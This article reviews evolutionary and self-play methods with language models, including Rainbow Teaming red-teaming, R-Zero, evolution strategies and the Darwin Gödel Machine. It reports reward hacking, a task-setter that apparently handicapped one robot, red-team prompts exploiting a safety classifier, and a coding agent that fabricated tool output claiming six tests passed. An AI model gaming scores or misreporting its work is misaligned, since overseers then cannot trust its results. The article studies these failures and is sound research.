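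In early experiments with ACES, the generating model wrote simple, generic puzzles with descriptions that listed the requested skills, whether or not the puzzles needed them. The labelling model copied those skills into its labels, which put the puzzles in rare cells. ACES then used these puzzles as examples unusually often, probably because a puzzle in a sparse part of the grid is among the nearest neighbours of many empty cells. As a result, the misleading descriptions spread to later puzzles.

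Because the request named the skills, the description naturally repeated them, and the archive then rewarded the repetition. Dharna and colleagues add that the test where this happened started with only three puzzles and ended with most cells filled, which looked like a great success.

Pourcel and colleagues fixed this by having a model write the description separately, without seeing the requested skills. They also checked variety with several numerical representations of the puzzles that the search had not used, as a kind of held-out test. Difficulty was harder to fake than the labels because it depended on attempts to solve the puzzle. However, a puzzle that randomly accepted any answer one time in 50 could still look both solvable and very hard. Pourcel and colleagues did not observe any such puzzles.

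### Attacks that misled the safety judge

Even when every candidate is labeled correctly, a search can exploit errors in the score and fill its cells with candidates that don't work. This happened during the development of *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), a method for red teaming, or probing a model for weaknesses. It uses MAP-Elites to collect prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, and sorts them by features such as the type of harm and the style of attack. Variety is useful because developers want to find and repair many different weaknesses. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), variety may also make the search easier, since a prompt that works for one kind of harm may work for another after small changes.

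Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on the project, told Dharna and colleagues that the first version scored each prompt by the probability that a safety classifier gave to the target model's answer being unsafe. The search found some prompts that worked. It also found strange prompts, unlike anything in the classifier's training data, for which the classifier rated safe answers as unsafe, and these failed attacks filled the archive.

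The team replaced the classifier, which scored each candidate separately, with a judge that compared candidates. *Rainbow Teaming* reports that the version with scores overfitted its classifier and did worse when a second judge evaluated the results, while the version with comparisons kept improving. One likely reason is that an archive keeps a mistaken high score, just as it keeps a lucky one, whereas with comparisons the stored prompt has to win again each time a challenger arrives. The switch also brought in a different judge, so part of the benefit may not come from comparison. Pourcel and colleagues warn that searches can exploit any kind of AI feedback, which includes feedback from an AI judge that compares candidates.

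### AI agents in place of human artists

Labels and scores can both go wrong, so researchers have also tried evolution with almost no goal. Picbreeder, a website launched in 2008, let people evolve pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by computing the brightness and colour of every point from its coordinates. Visitors picked the pictures they liked, the site showed them mutated versions, and they could publish the results for others to continue. They evolved faces, animals and cars that nobody had planned.

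*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the site and replaced the people with agents based on a model that reads both images and text, usually Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session, an agent sees 100 published pictures and starts from one of them or from random ones. It then chooses parents from 15 pictures at a time for 20 generations and publishes one picture with a title. Fresh copies of the model rate the published pictures. The team ran 2,000 sessions per experiment and repeated each experiment with six random seeds.

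Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, a summary by the company behind much of the work, states that the agents had no target image and no explicit definition of progress. But their instructions called for pictures that resembled familiar objects, which gave them a loose goal. Visitors to the original site could choose whatever they liked, so the comparison with humans is not perfectly fair.

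The agents often continued from the same few pictures and seldom started from scratch. They also made smaller conceptual leaps than people did. Earle and colleagues traced the published ancestors of two similar pictures of cars. The human line went from a face to an eye, a frog and a car. The agents' line went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and a car. This is only one pair of pictures, but the agents' archives also contained dozens of slight variations on the same form. When the agents could choose when to publish, they published almost every small change, so the researchers fixed the length of a session.

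To make the agents more varied, the researchers had a language model write 1,000 personality traits, such as a liking for images that evoke campfire smoke. Each session used one trait, drawn at random from a pool of 10, 100 or 1,000.

The table compares the archives on four measures. Recall is how closely the pictures match a list of 1,824 common things. The two coverage measures show how widely an archive spreads, based on the pictures themselves (visual) or on captions that a model wrote for them (semantic). Balance is low when most pictures descend from a few parents.

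| Who chose the pictures | Recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Agents without personalities | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Agents with 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| Agents with 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| Agents with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
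| Random choices | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

Without personalities, the agents' archives had barely more coverage than random choices did. A pool of 1,000 personalities closed about three quarters of the gap to humans in visual coverage and the whole gap in semantic coverage. Balance rose well above the human level, but random choices scored highest on that measure, so a higher score is not necessarily better.

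A pool of ten personalities improved coverage only a little. Each personality could usually find one of its own earlier pictures among the 100 available and continue from it. One agent, whose trait was searching for terracotta red, filled part of the archive with nearly identical red squares. With 1,000 personalities, an agent more often had to start from a picture that did not suit its trait, which may have led it to explore new directions.

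Some of the apparent gain in semantic coverage is doubtful. With many personalities, 10 to 20 per cent of the archive consisted of dense, mostly grey patterns that people could not interpret. Earle and colleagues compare these to adversarial images, in which a model detects things that people do not see. If the captioning model gives each pattern a different caption, an archive of noise appears to contain many subjects. The researchers suggest captioning each picture several times and checking whether the captions agree, but have not yet done so.

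The researchers also tried a simpler change, replacing a quarter of the agents' choices within a session with random ones. Semantic coverage rose from 0.696 to 0.717 and recall stayed about the same. More randomness than that made the pictures harder to recognise. They have not yet combined random choices with personalities.

Sakana AI concludes that people are better at recognising a lucky accident, refining it and then making a larger leap. The car example fits this conclusion, but the experiment did not isolate this ability. The original site also had many real people with different tastes, and even 1,000 one-sentence traits given to a single model may be a poor substitute for them.

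### Measured variety and useful variety

An archive can also look more varied than it is without any false labels or noise. *QD-Rec* (2026) describes a system that evolves recommendations and uses a language model to decide whether each new entry is novel. The archive kept growing, but the average difference in meaning between its entries changed little after about 100 evaluations. This is probably because the model compared each entry only with its nearest neighbours, so an entry could differ from those and still lie inside the region the archive already covered. The extra entries might be useful to someone who wants finer choices within that region, but they do not show that the search was reaching new regions.

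Comparing programs by behaviour as well as by code makes sense, since different code can behave identically. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) samples 50 programs from each of ten islands and measures how much their behaviour differs within and between islands. Such a check could reveal converging islands before the scores stop improving.

Even real variety does not always help a search. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, ran the same evolutionary loop with 15 language models on eight tasks and analysed 72,000 candidates. Models that produced more novel candidates did not get better results. The best predictor of success was how often a model improved on the best solution so far, usually by a small amount. Novelty made an improvement more likely only when the search stayed close to good solutions. One small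 model kept producing very different routes for the travelling salesman problem, but hardly any were shorter.

This is evidence against rewarding novelty for its own sake, but weaker evidence against keeping a varied archive. Zhang and colleagues always bred from the top fifth of the population, so an unusual candidate with a low score could not leave descendants. Their runs also lasted only 30 generations. The car that people bred on Picbreeder descended from a picture of a frog, and a search that kept only the most car-like pictures would probably have discarded the frog.

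## Populations that train against each other

In the searches described so far, the designer usually supplied the test, and it changed only when somebody revised it. In coevolution the test changes by itself, because each candidate's score depends on other candidates that are also evolving. Sims's creatures that competed for a cube were an early example.

### Why designers use coevolution

A fixed test may be too hard for the first generation and too easy for the hundredth. Opponents that evolve alongside a candidate start out about as bad as it is and become harder to beat as it improves, so nobody has to design a series of increasingly difficult tasks. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, add that a new strategy on one side can make the other side's old one useless, pushing that side to find a replacement. Competition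 also suits games, where it is easy to see who won but hard to measure how good a player is. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) cites simulated agents that learned to use tools by playing hide-and-seek against each other.

However, Simione and Nolfi report that in earlier experiments the populations usually went round in circles.

### Cycling, forgetting and disengagement

In *cycling*, populations repeatedly abandon and rediscover strategies. *Forgetting*, as *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) defines it, occurs when a population evolves and loses the ability to beat an opponent. In *disengagement*, one side becomes so much stronger that the scores no longer separate better candidates from worse ones.

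Even rock-paper-scissors can produce cycling and forgetting. Suppose that 60 of 100 players always play rock, 30 always play paper and 10 always play scissors. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and a player's score is its average result against the whole population. Rock beats the 10 per cent who play scissors and loses to the 30 per cent who play paper, so it scores 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. Paper scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and scissors scores 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. If a player's average number of offspring is 1 plus its score, the next generation has 60 × 0.8 = 48 players of rock, 30 × 1.5 = 45 of paper and 10 × 0.7 = 7 of scissors. The table continues the calculation, rounded to whole players.

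| Generation | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average score | Average score against generation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 48 | 45 | 7 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 13 | 78 | 9 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 1 | 72 | 27 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 1 | 30 | 69 | 0 | −0.06 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the average score is always zero, because every win for one player is a loss for another, even as the population changes from mostly rock to mostly paper to mostly scissors. Selection favours the current winners in every generation, yet generation 8 would lose slightly more often than it won against generation 1. By then most of the population plays scissors, and rock, which beats scissors, has nearly died out. In a real population of 100, rock might disappear, and scissors would then take over until a mutation recreated rock.

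With two separate populations, such as predators and prey, average scores can change, but they are just as hard to interpret. If the predators' score rises, the predators may have improved or the prey may have got worse. If both scores stay flat, both sides may have stopped improving or both may be improving equally fast. Simione and Nolfi therefore distinguish progress against current opponents (local), against earlier ones (historical) and against all possible ones (global). In their main experiment with simulated robots, the predators became better hunters even though their score against current prey fell over time. Predators from generation 150,000 scored about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000, compared with 0.25 against prey of their own generation.

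Disengagement is more likely when the game favours one side, according to *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021). If only catches count and no predator catches anything, a predator that nearly succeeds scores the same as one that never moves. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) describes an attempt to prevent this by rewarding individuals whose opponents got widely varying scores. The attempt failed because those individuals were rarely very challenging opponents.

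The same thing can happen between language models. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), one model writes problems and another solves them. Under one training method, the solver began to give nearly the same answer each time it attempted a given problem, so it solved most problems either always or never. The problem-writing model then had few problems of intermediate difficulty to learn from.

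### A task-setter that appeared to take sides

PAIRED, a method that Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a task-setter together with two players, called the protagonist and the antagonist. The task-setter's reward is

antagonist's score − protagonist's score

The antagonist is also trained to widen the gap between the two players' scores, while the protagonist is trained to narrow it. There is no gap when a task is impossible or trivial, because both players get the same score, so the task-setter should do best with tasks that one player can do and the other can't yet.

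Dennis and colleagues also tried the method in simulated robotics, where the task-setter changed the resistance of a robot's joint while the robot was moving, but training did not work. Dharna and colleagues report that the task-setter appeared to apply noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and to make the task easier for the antagonist. Suppose both robots would score 50 under equal conditions. If interference lowers the protagonist's score to 10 and help raises the antagonist's to 90, the rewarded gap grows from 0 to 80 although neither robot has learned anything.

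The researchers did not fully establish how the task-setter told the robots apart. Once the two had begun to move differently, a robot's current position may have been enough to show which one it was. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the antagonist might even have learned to return to positions that identified it.

PAIRED uses reinforcement learning, but the failure comes from the incentive, so an evolutionary search that selected task-setters by the same gap would favour the same behaviour. Adding old opponents or more varied robots would not change that incentive. Making the task-setter choose the forces before each trial and apply the same ones to both robots would probably help more.

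### Language models that write their own questions

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, started with two copies of a language model and no human-written questions or answers. One copy, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and the other, the Solver, answers them. The two take turns to learn by reinforcement learning. The Solver answers each new question ten times, and the Challenger's reward is

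1 − 2 × |p − 0.5| − repetition penalty

where p is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. Before the penalty, a question earns 1 if five answers agree, 0.4 if eight agree and 0 if all ten do. The penalty grows with the number of similarly worded questions in the same batch. The Solver then trains on questions where between three and seven answers agreed, and its reward depends on matching the most common answer. Nothing in the loop checks whether that answer is correct.

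This worked at first. The average score of a model with 4 billion parameters on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds, but fell to 46.5 in the fourth. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round. The rewards could not have revealed the decline, because they measured only agreement among the Solver's own answers.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, measured the diversity of the questions by the variety of their two-word sequences. This measure fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It later rose again, but the questions were also getting much longer, and longer questions naturally contain more different word pairs. A fixed model got more of the questions wrong as training went on, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to the questions' length rather than to any need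 for deeper reasoning.

In R-Few, the Challenger sees up to five human-written examples each time it writes a question, and the Solver trains on a mix of human and generated questions. The human examples are a random sample of 1 or 5 per cent (about 2,300 or 11,600) of a collection of 232,000. Question length and diversity stayed stable. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. It includes General-Reasoner, a model trained on the whole collection.

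| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1 per cent | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5 per cent | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The human examples may not account for all of the improvement, because R-Few also gave the Challenger some practice in the required format and changed how it chose the Solver's questions. Removing either change from the larger model lowered its mathematics average by about 2 points. The researchers did not test a version that lacked only the human data.

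In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) kept a similar loop improving without human questions. They first ran R-Zero for five rounds, and the smaller model's mathematics average dropped to 42.9, almost back to where it started. Another language model judged that 71 per cent of R-Zero's new questions duplicated earlier ones, rising to 84 per cent in later rounds. R-Zero's repetition penalty fell during the same period because it compared only the wording of questions within a batch. It would not detect that a puzzle about chickens and rabbits needs the same equations as one about cars and wheels. R-Diverse stores past questions and compares short programs that solve them, so it can penalise questions that repeat earlier batches or reuse the same mathematics in different words. With R-Diverse, the same model improved in every round and reached 52.6.

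In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) suspect that self-play works better in games because the rules limit what a player can do. A Go opponent has to play well to stay challenging, but a question can divide a model's answers just because it is badly posed. They blocked a random quarter of the vocabulary of the Challenger, the model that writes the questions, in each batch so that it could not rely on fixed phrases. The larger model's average score rose from 39.4 to 43.8, but the smaller model's fell from 38.3 to 36.5.

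*MM-Zero* (2026) used a related loop to train models that read images, and they were still improving after five rounds, so models trained this way don't always get worse within a few rounds.

### Programs that fight for a computer's memory

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, tested for lasting progress in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Small programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer, and each tries to make the others crash. Warriors can overwrite one another's code, for example with an instruction that stops any program that runs it.

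In each round, a language model wrote and mutated warriors, MAP-Elites kept a varied archive of them, and selection favoured those that did best against the champions of earlier rounds, which stayed fixed. The researchers ran this 96 times, each time starting from a different human-written warrior, and tested the champions against 317 held-out human-written warriors.

A simpler experiment shows why they needed that test. When they evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones, the evolved warriors together beat or drew with 96 per cent of the human-written warriors. But the average evolved warrior beat or drew with only 28 per cent, so most were specialists.

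Over many rounds of coevolution, the champions' average success against the held-out warriors rose. One of the best champions beat or drew with about 85 per cent of them. This is good evidence of real progress, though only against a fixed set of human strategies. The champions' behaviour also changed less and less from round to round. The researchers expected some slowing, since each new champion makes up a smaller share of a growing set of opponents.

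The champions from the 96 runs also became more alike in behaviour, which the researchers measured by each champion's results against the human warriors, but their code stayed as varied as before. The convergence was weak and visible only in statistics across many runs. Some of it may follow from the improvement, because champions that beat nearly every human warrior necessarily have similar results.

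### Old opponents, outside tests and human data

Keeping old champions as opponents seems to be a good defence against cycling. Kumar and colleagues found 77 per cent fewer three-way cycles, in which champion A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, when warriors evolved against a full history of champions than when they evolved against only the latest one. But success against the held-out warriors rose in both cases, so the full history was not necessary for progress.

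An archive of past champions can also make a population too specialised. Simione and Nolfi describe an earlier experiment in which robots evolved against every past champion. The robots got better at beating those champions but were less effective overall than robots evolved without an archive.

Simione and Nolfi instead kept some current opponents out of training. From a population of 80, they evolved ten robots against ten opponents for 100 generations, then tested them against all 80 opponents. They kept the best 80 of the old and new robots combined. A robot that had improved against its ten opponents by getting worse against the other 70 would probably not survive this step. Predators made measurable global progress until about generation 80,000 and prey until about 120,000, while ordinary coevolution showed no lasting progress. This predator-prey world evidently had room for more sophisticated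 strategies, although *Neuroevolution in Games* (2014) had suggested that such worlds might have none.

Programs that do well against their training opponents can still do badly against unfamiliar ones. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, used language models to evolve programs for a capture-the-flag game between teams of three vessels. An existing system with a fixed set of opponents produced programs that won 78 per cent of games against those opponents but only 34 per cent against five that were not used in training. Programs from the researchers' own system won 74 and 62 per cent. That system added past champions to the set of opponents, gave more weight to the hardest opponent, and retested promising programs over 20 games per opponent instead of three.

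The longer tests may have mattered most. Scores from three games barely correlated with scores from 20 to 40 games, and removing the longer tests did more damage than removing the past champions. The researchers ran each comparison only once, so the order of importance is uncertain.

Human data can correct errors that an archive of questions from earlier rounds would preserve. Wang and colleagues warn that a model and its evaluator often settle on shared blind spots when they adapt to each other. The archived questions may have the same blind spots, whereas human-written questions come from outside the loop. However, Yu and colleagues found that human examples from a subject tended to help most with that subject, so choosing a few thousand examples to stabilise the training also influences what the model becomes good at.

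## Evolution strategies applied to language model weights

Experiments on language models include a comparison group, which the collected stories of evolved creatures and programs lacked. Since 2025, researchers have trained the same models on the same tasks with evolution strategies and with reinforcement learning, and compared how often each method produces reward hacking.

### The update rule

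A language model has billions of weights, which we can write as one long list, θ. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) repeat the following steps.

1. Make N noisy copies of the model. Copy n has the weights θ + σεₙ, where εₙ is a list of random numbers, one per weight, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number σ sets the size of the noise.
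2. Score each copy on the training task.
3. Subtract the average score from each copy's score and divide by the standard deviation of the scores. Call the result Zₙ. It is positive for copies that did better than average.
4. Discard the copies and update the weights:

new θ = θ + α × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N) ÷ N

α sets the step size. Suppose there are only two copies. One has noise of +1 in a certain weight and scores 0.8, and the other has noise of −1 in that weight and scores 0.6. The average score is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the Z values are +1 and −1. The average of Z times noise is (1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1)) ÷ 2 = 1, so the weight rises by α.

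Because the Z values have a mean of zero, this average is the covariance between Z and the noise. The rule therefore works much like the Price equation, with each weight as a trait.

### Why the neighbourhood matters

Evolution strategies try to raise the average score of all possible noisy copies of θ, which may differ from the score of θ itself. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that if the rule used raw scores instead of Z values, the expected update would point exactly in the direction that raises this average fastest.

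In a model with a single weight, an honest solution might score 0.6 over a wide range of values. An exploit might score 1 if the weight is within 0.1σ of one value, while all other weights near that value score 0. Normally distributed noise stays within 0.1σ of its mean only about 8 per cent of the time, so a model centred on the exploit would average about 0.08. Evolution strategies would therefore favour the honest solution, even though the exploit's peak score is higher. Harris's populations settled on broad plateaus for a similar reason.

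### The claim of less reward hacking

Qiu and colleagues trained seven models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They used only 30 noisy copies per step, while earlier work had used 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million weights. Evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for the best reinforcement learning method, GRPO. GRPO samples several answers to each question from one model and makes the better answers more likely.

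Much of that lead may come from a weak baseline. GRPO reached 14.8 per cent with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports 56.4 per cent for GRPO and 53.0 per cent for evolution strategies on the same model and task. These figures are peak accuracies during training, which raises both scores, but that can hardly explain so large a gap between the two GRPO results.

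The claim about reward hacking comes from a different experiment, in which Qiu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to give short answers. The score was

−|length of the answer − length of a reference answer|

This score does not depend on whether the answer is right. If the question is 3 + 5, any single character gets the full score. Models trained with GRPO sometimes exploited this by producing nonsense symbols instead of words. Models trained with evolution strategies scored about as well without doing so.

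Qiu and colleagues found that GRPO hacked the score only when the penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour was low or zero. Hacking occurred at penalty settings of 0 and 0.01 but not at 0.0167, where the mean reward was 0.911, compared with 0.919 for the best setting of evolution strategies. Evolution strategies needed no such penalty, which is a practical advantage because the right penalty probably differs from task to task.

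The evidence is very narrow. The experiment used one model, one flawed score, two training prompts and eight test prompts, with four runs per setting. Qiu and colleagues report two settings of evolution strategies in their main comparison, which gives eight runs, none of which showed hacking. If the true rate of hacking were 20 per cent, all eight runs would still be clean about 17 per cent of the time. They do not say how many of the GRPO runs showed hacking.

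### Their explanation and a counterexample

Qiu and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. One is the neighbourhood effect, since a hacked solution usually has few good solutions around it. The other is that the two methods add randomness in different places. GRPO picks every token of an answer partly at random, which gives it many chances to produce, by chance, a nonsense symbol that scores well. Evolution strategies add randomness to the weights, and each noisy copy then always picks its most likely token. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they lack direct evidence for the mechanism.

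Researchers could test the neighbourhood explanation. If it is right, a model that learned to hack through GRPO should lose its high score quickly when noise is added to its weights, and models trained with evolution strategies should hack more often as σ gets smaller. If neither happened, that would be evidence against the explanation. Even if the explanation is right, evolution strategies could still find an exploit that keeps working when the weights change a little.

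Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, seem to have encountered such an exploit. (Three of the four authors also worked on the study by Qiu and colleagues.) The team asked a model trivia questions and, separately, whether it knew the answers. In one experiment, they trained the model with evolution strategies, rewarding it only when its claim to know or not know matched whether it answered correctly. A model can earn that reward every time by never answering correctly and always claiming ignorance. The trained model responded "I don't know" to every trivia question, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

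A smaller step size prevented the complete collapse, but accuracy still fell from 42.9 to 35.7 per cent. When Park and colleagues also rewarded correct answers, accuracy was 41.9 per cent and the model became much better at distinguishing questions it could answer from those it could not. Refusing to answer is a simple behaviour that many neighbouring sets of weights can probably produce, so averaging over them would not remove it.

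Evolution strategies also found the endless points in Q*bert and trained the Doom player that made fireballs disappear, so they clearly can hack rewards. They might still do so less often than reinforcement learning, but Park and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether they do, because it did not include reinforcement learning with the same flawed reward. A fair test would use many different flaws and compare the methods at equal scores, since a method that learns less also has less opportunity to hack.

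### Forgetting earlier abilities

A model can learn its new task as intended and still get worse at others. Abdi and colleagues tested this in January 2026 by training the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on 200 Countdown puzzles and repeatedly measuring its performance during training on HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text.

With evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that and ended about 10 per cent below its best. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 steps, evolution strategies had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far from their starting point as GRPO had. GRPO left about 95 per cent of the weights almost unchanged, while evolution strategies changed most of them.

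Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to these large, widespread changes. Their experiment, which used one model, one new task and one old task, shows that the two occurred together, but not that the size of the changes caused the forgetting.

### A random walk through the weights

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain why the weights move so far. Most changes to a large model's weights have almost no effect on its score in a given task. In those directions the Z values are unrelated to the noise, but with only 30 copies the average of Z times noise does not come out at exactly zero. The leftover noise moves the weights a little at each step, and nothing pulls them back. After T steps in a model with d weights, this random walk gives

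expected squared distance = α² × T × d ÷ N

Hoy and colleagues trained a Qwen model with about 4 billion weights, using α = 0.00075 and N = 30. For 100 steps, the formula predicts a distance of about 87. They measured 87.3 for evolution strategies and 1.0 for GRPO, though the two methods reached nearly the same accuracy on Countdown. Almost all of the movement under evolution strategies was therefore drift that the task did not require. Similarly, when Ba and colleagues reset the smaller weight changes to zero, accuracy on the training task stayed about the same until they had removed most of the changes.

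Drift can still affect other abilities. Hoy and colleagues trained their model on four tasks in a row. With 300 steps per task, evolution strategies did best on each task alone, but the model got much worse at earlier tasks as training went on. With 100 steps it was mostly stable, though its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent, while the score with GRPO rose slightly. On a test of following instructions, the score rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 with GRPO.

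Shorter training did not keep every model from losing accuracy on an earlier task. Hoy and colleagues repeated the sequence once with a Llama model, again using 100 steps per task. With evolution strategies, the model's accuracy on Countdown fell from 37.4 per cent just after it trained on that task to 20.3 per cent at the end of the sequence. With GRPO, it rose from 37.8 to 40.3 per cent.

These results also limit another claim by Qiu and colleagues, who found that evolution strategies changed the model's output probabilities less than GRPO did and took this as a sign that the model kept its earlier abilities. But they measured the change on short questions like those in training. Hoy and colleagues also found a smaller change on Countdown after training on it, but larger changes on tasks the model was not currently learning.

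### Replies and remedies

In May 2026, Qiu and several colleagues from the same laboratory replied with *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues, 2026), which argues that "performance drift" describes the effect better than irreversible forgetting. In one experiment, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points over the first 300 steps and later returned to its original level. A random walk can restore an ability, but not reliably. Across three runs with the same number of copies, HellaSwag accuracy ended 8.2 points lower on average, with a standard deviation of 9.0.

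They found that GRPO can also cause forgetting. Training a model on logic puzzles with GRPO badly damaged its performance on school mathematics. Across all their combinations of models and tasks, however, the median change in earlier abilities was −2.5 points for evolution strategies and +0.3 for GRPO.

Using more copies, as the formula for the random walk suggests, reduced the harm to other tasks. With 30 copies, Countdown training lowered average accuracy on six other tasks by 5.2 points. With 128 copies the drop was 0.6 points, and with 256 accuracy rose by 0.3 points. Anchored weight decay, a remedy that takes less computation, pulls the weights slightly back towards their original values after each step. With 30 copies, it cut the drop to about 1 point and added only 1 to 2 per cent to the running time, but it also reduced the gain on Countdown by 1 to 1.5 points.

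Even with these remedies, the weights moved more than ten times as far as under GRPO, but the model's outputs on earlier tasks changed by a similar amount. So how far the weights move does not by itself determine how much a model forgets.

In August, Ba and colleagues reported little forgetting in four models, although evolution strategies moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did. They suspect that Abdi and colleagues' model had overfitted its small training set. Overfitting may be part of the explanation, but Schweighofer and colleagues also trained on 200 examples, and using more copies nearly eliminated the forgetting, as we'd expect if the random walk caused most of it.

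The table compares the four studies. For Ba and colleagues, it shows the average changes on five tasks not used in training, for the three models they trained on school mathematics.

| Study | Measure of earlier abilities | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdi and colleagues | HellaSwag | About 10 per cent below its best | Stable |
| Hoy and colleagues | MMLU, after four tasks | −3.7 points | +0.8 points |
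| Schweighofer and colleagues | Median over many settings | −2.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Ba and colleagues | Accuracy of a single answer | +0.1, +1.5 and −0.5 points | +0.7, +2.3 and +0.9 points |

Ba and colleagues conclude that evolution strategies preserved other abilities better than GRPO did, but the comparison depends on how many answers a model gives. The chance that at least one of 32 answers is correct rose on average for all three models under evolution strategies and fell under GRPO. When only a single answer counted, GRPO did better with all three.

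### What forgetting could mean for safety training

All four studies measured knowledge, reasoning or instruction following. None of these measures shows whether a model still refuses harmful requests, and Schweighofer and colleagues leave safety to future work. The claim that evolution strategies weaken safety training is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, because developers train refusals into the same weights and a score for arithmetic puzzles does not reward preserving them. But the drift does not harm every ability, and refusals may be robust.

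Small losses could matter more for safety than for general knowledge. Suppose a model refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests before training and 97 per cent afterwards. The number of harmful answers triples, although a two-point fall would look minor on a knowledge test. If someone makes 32 independent attempts, the chance of at least one harmful answer rises from about 28 to 62 per cent. Ba and colleagues' measure is useful in mathematics, where a checker can pick out the one correct answer, but for refusals one failure in 32 may be enough to do harm.

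The risk would probably grow the longer training runs, because the random walk continues after the task score has stopped improving. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend evolution strategies for agents that keep learning after release, but such agents could also lose safe behaviour in other ways. Until someone has measured the effect on refusals, developers who use the method should stop training once the task score levels off, and should test refusals throughout training and at the end. Anchored weight decay takes little enough compute to include as a precaution, but it needs the same tests because nobody has shown that it preserves refusals.

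## Agents that rewrite themselves and lose safe behaviour

Evolution strategies change a model's weights. Some agents keep the weights fixed and instead rewrite what surrounds the model, such as the code that calls it, its saved notes and its tools. People can read these changes, but a change that looks harmless can still make an agent less safe.

### A coding agent that edits its own code

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Nobody can prove this about changes to real software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The experiment started with one coding agent, made up of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a simple file editor. Each round has four steps.

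1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scorers with few children have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent analyses logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on coding tasks. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

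The agents cannot change the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software, while the original agent solved 20 per cent. In 2025 the best agent's score roughly matched that of the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, though some closed systems did better. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents. A version of the system that always edited the latest agent did worse.

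The improvement is too large to be luck, since the strongest agents attempted 200 tasks, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points. The best agent also solved 28.9 per cent of the tasks on Polyglot, a coding benchmark that was not used to select it, while the original agent solved 14.2 per cent. But the gain from better software around a model depends on the model, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that newer models can do well on these benchmarks with simpler software.

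### A perfect score without a solution

In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool. In one log it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none. Such false logs stayed in the model's context, so the agent later treated its code as tested, according to *The Darwin Gödel Machine* by Sakana AI, which helped build the system.

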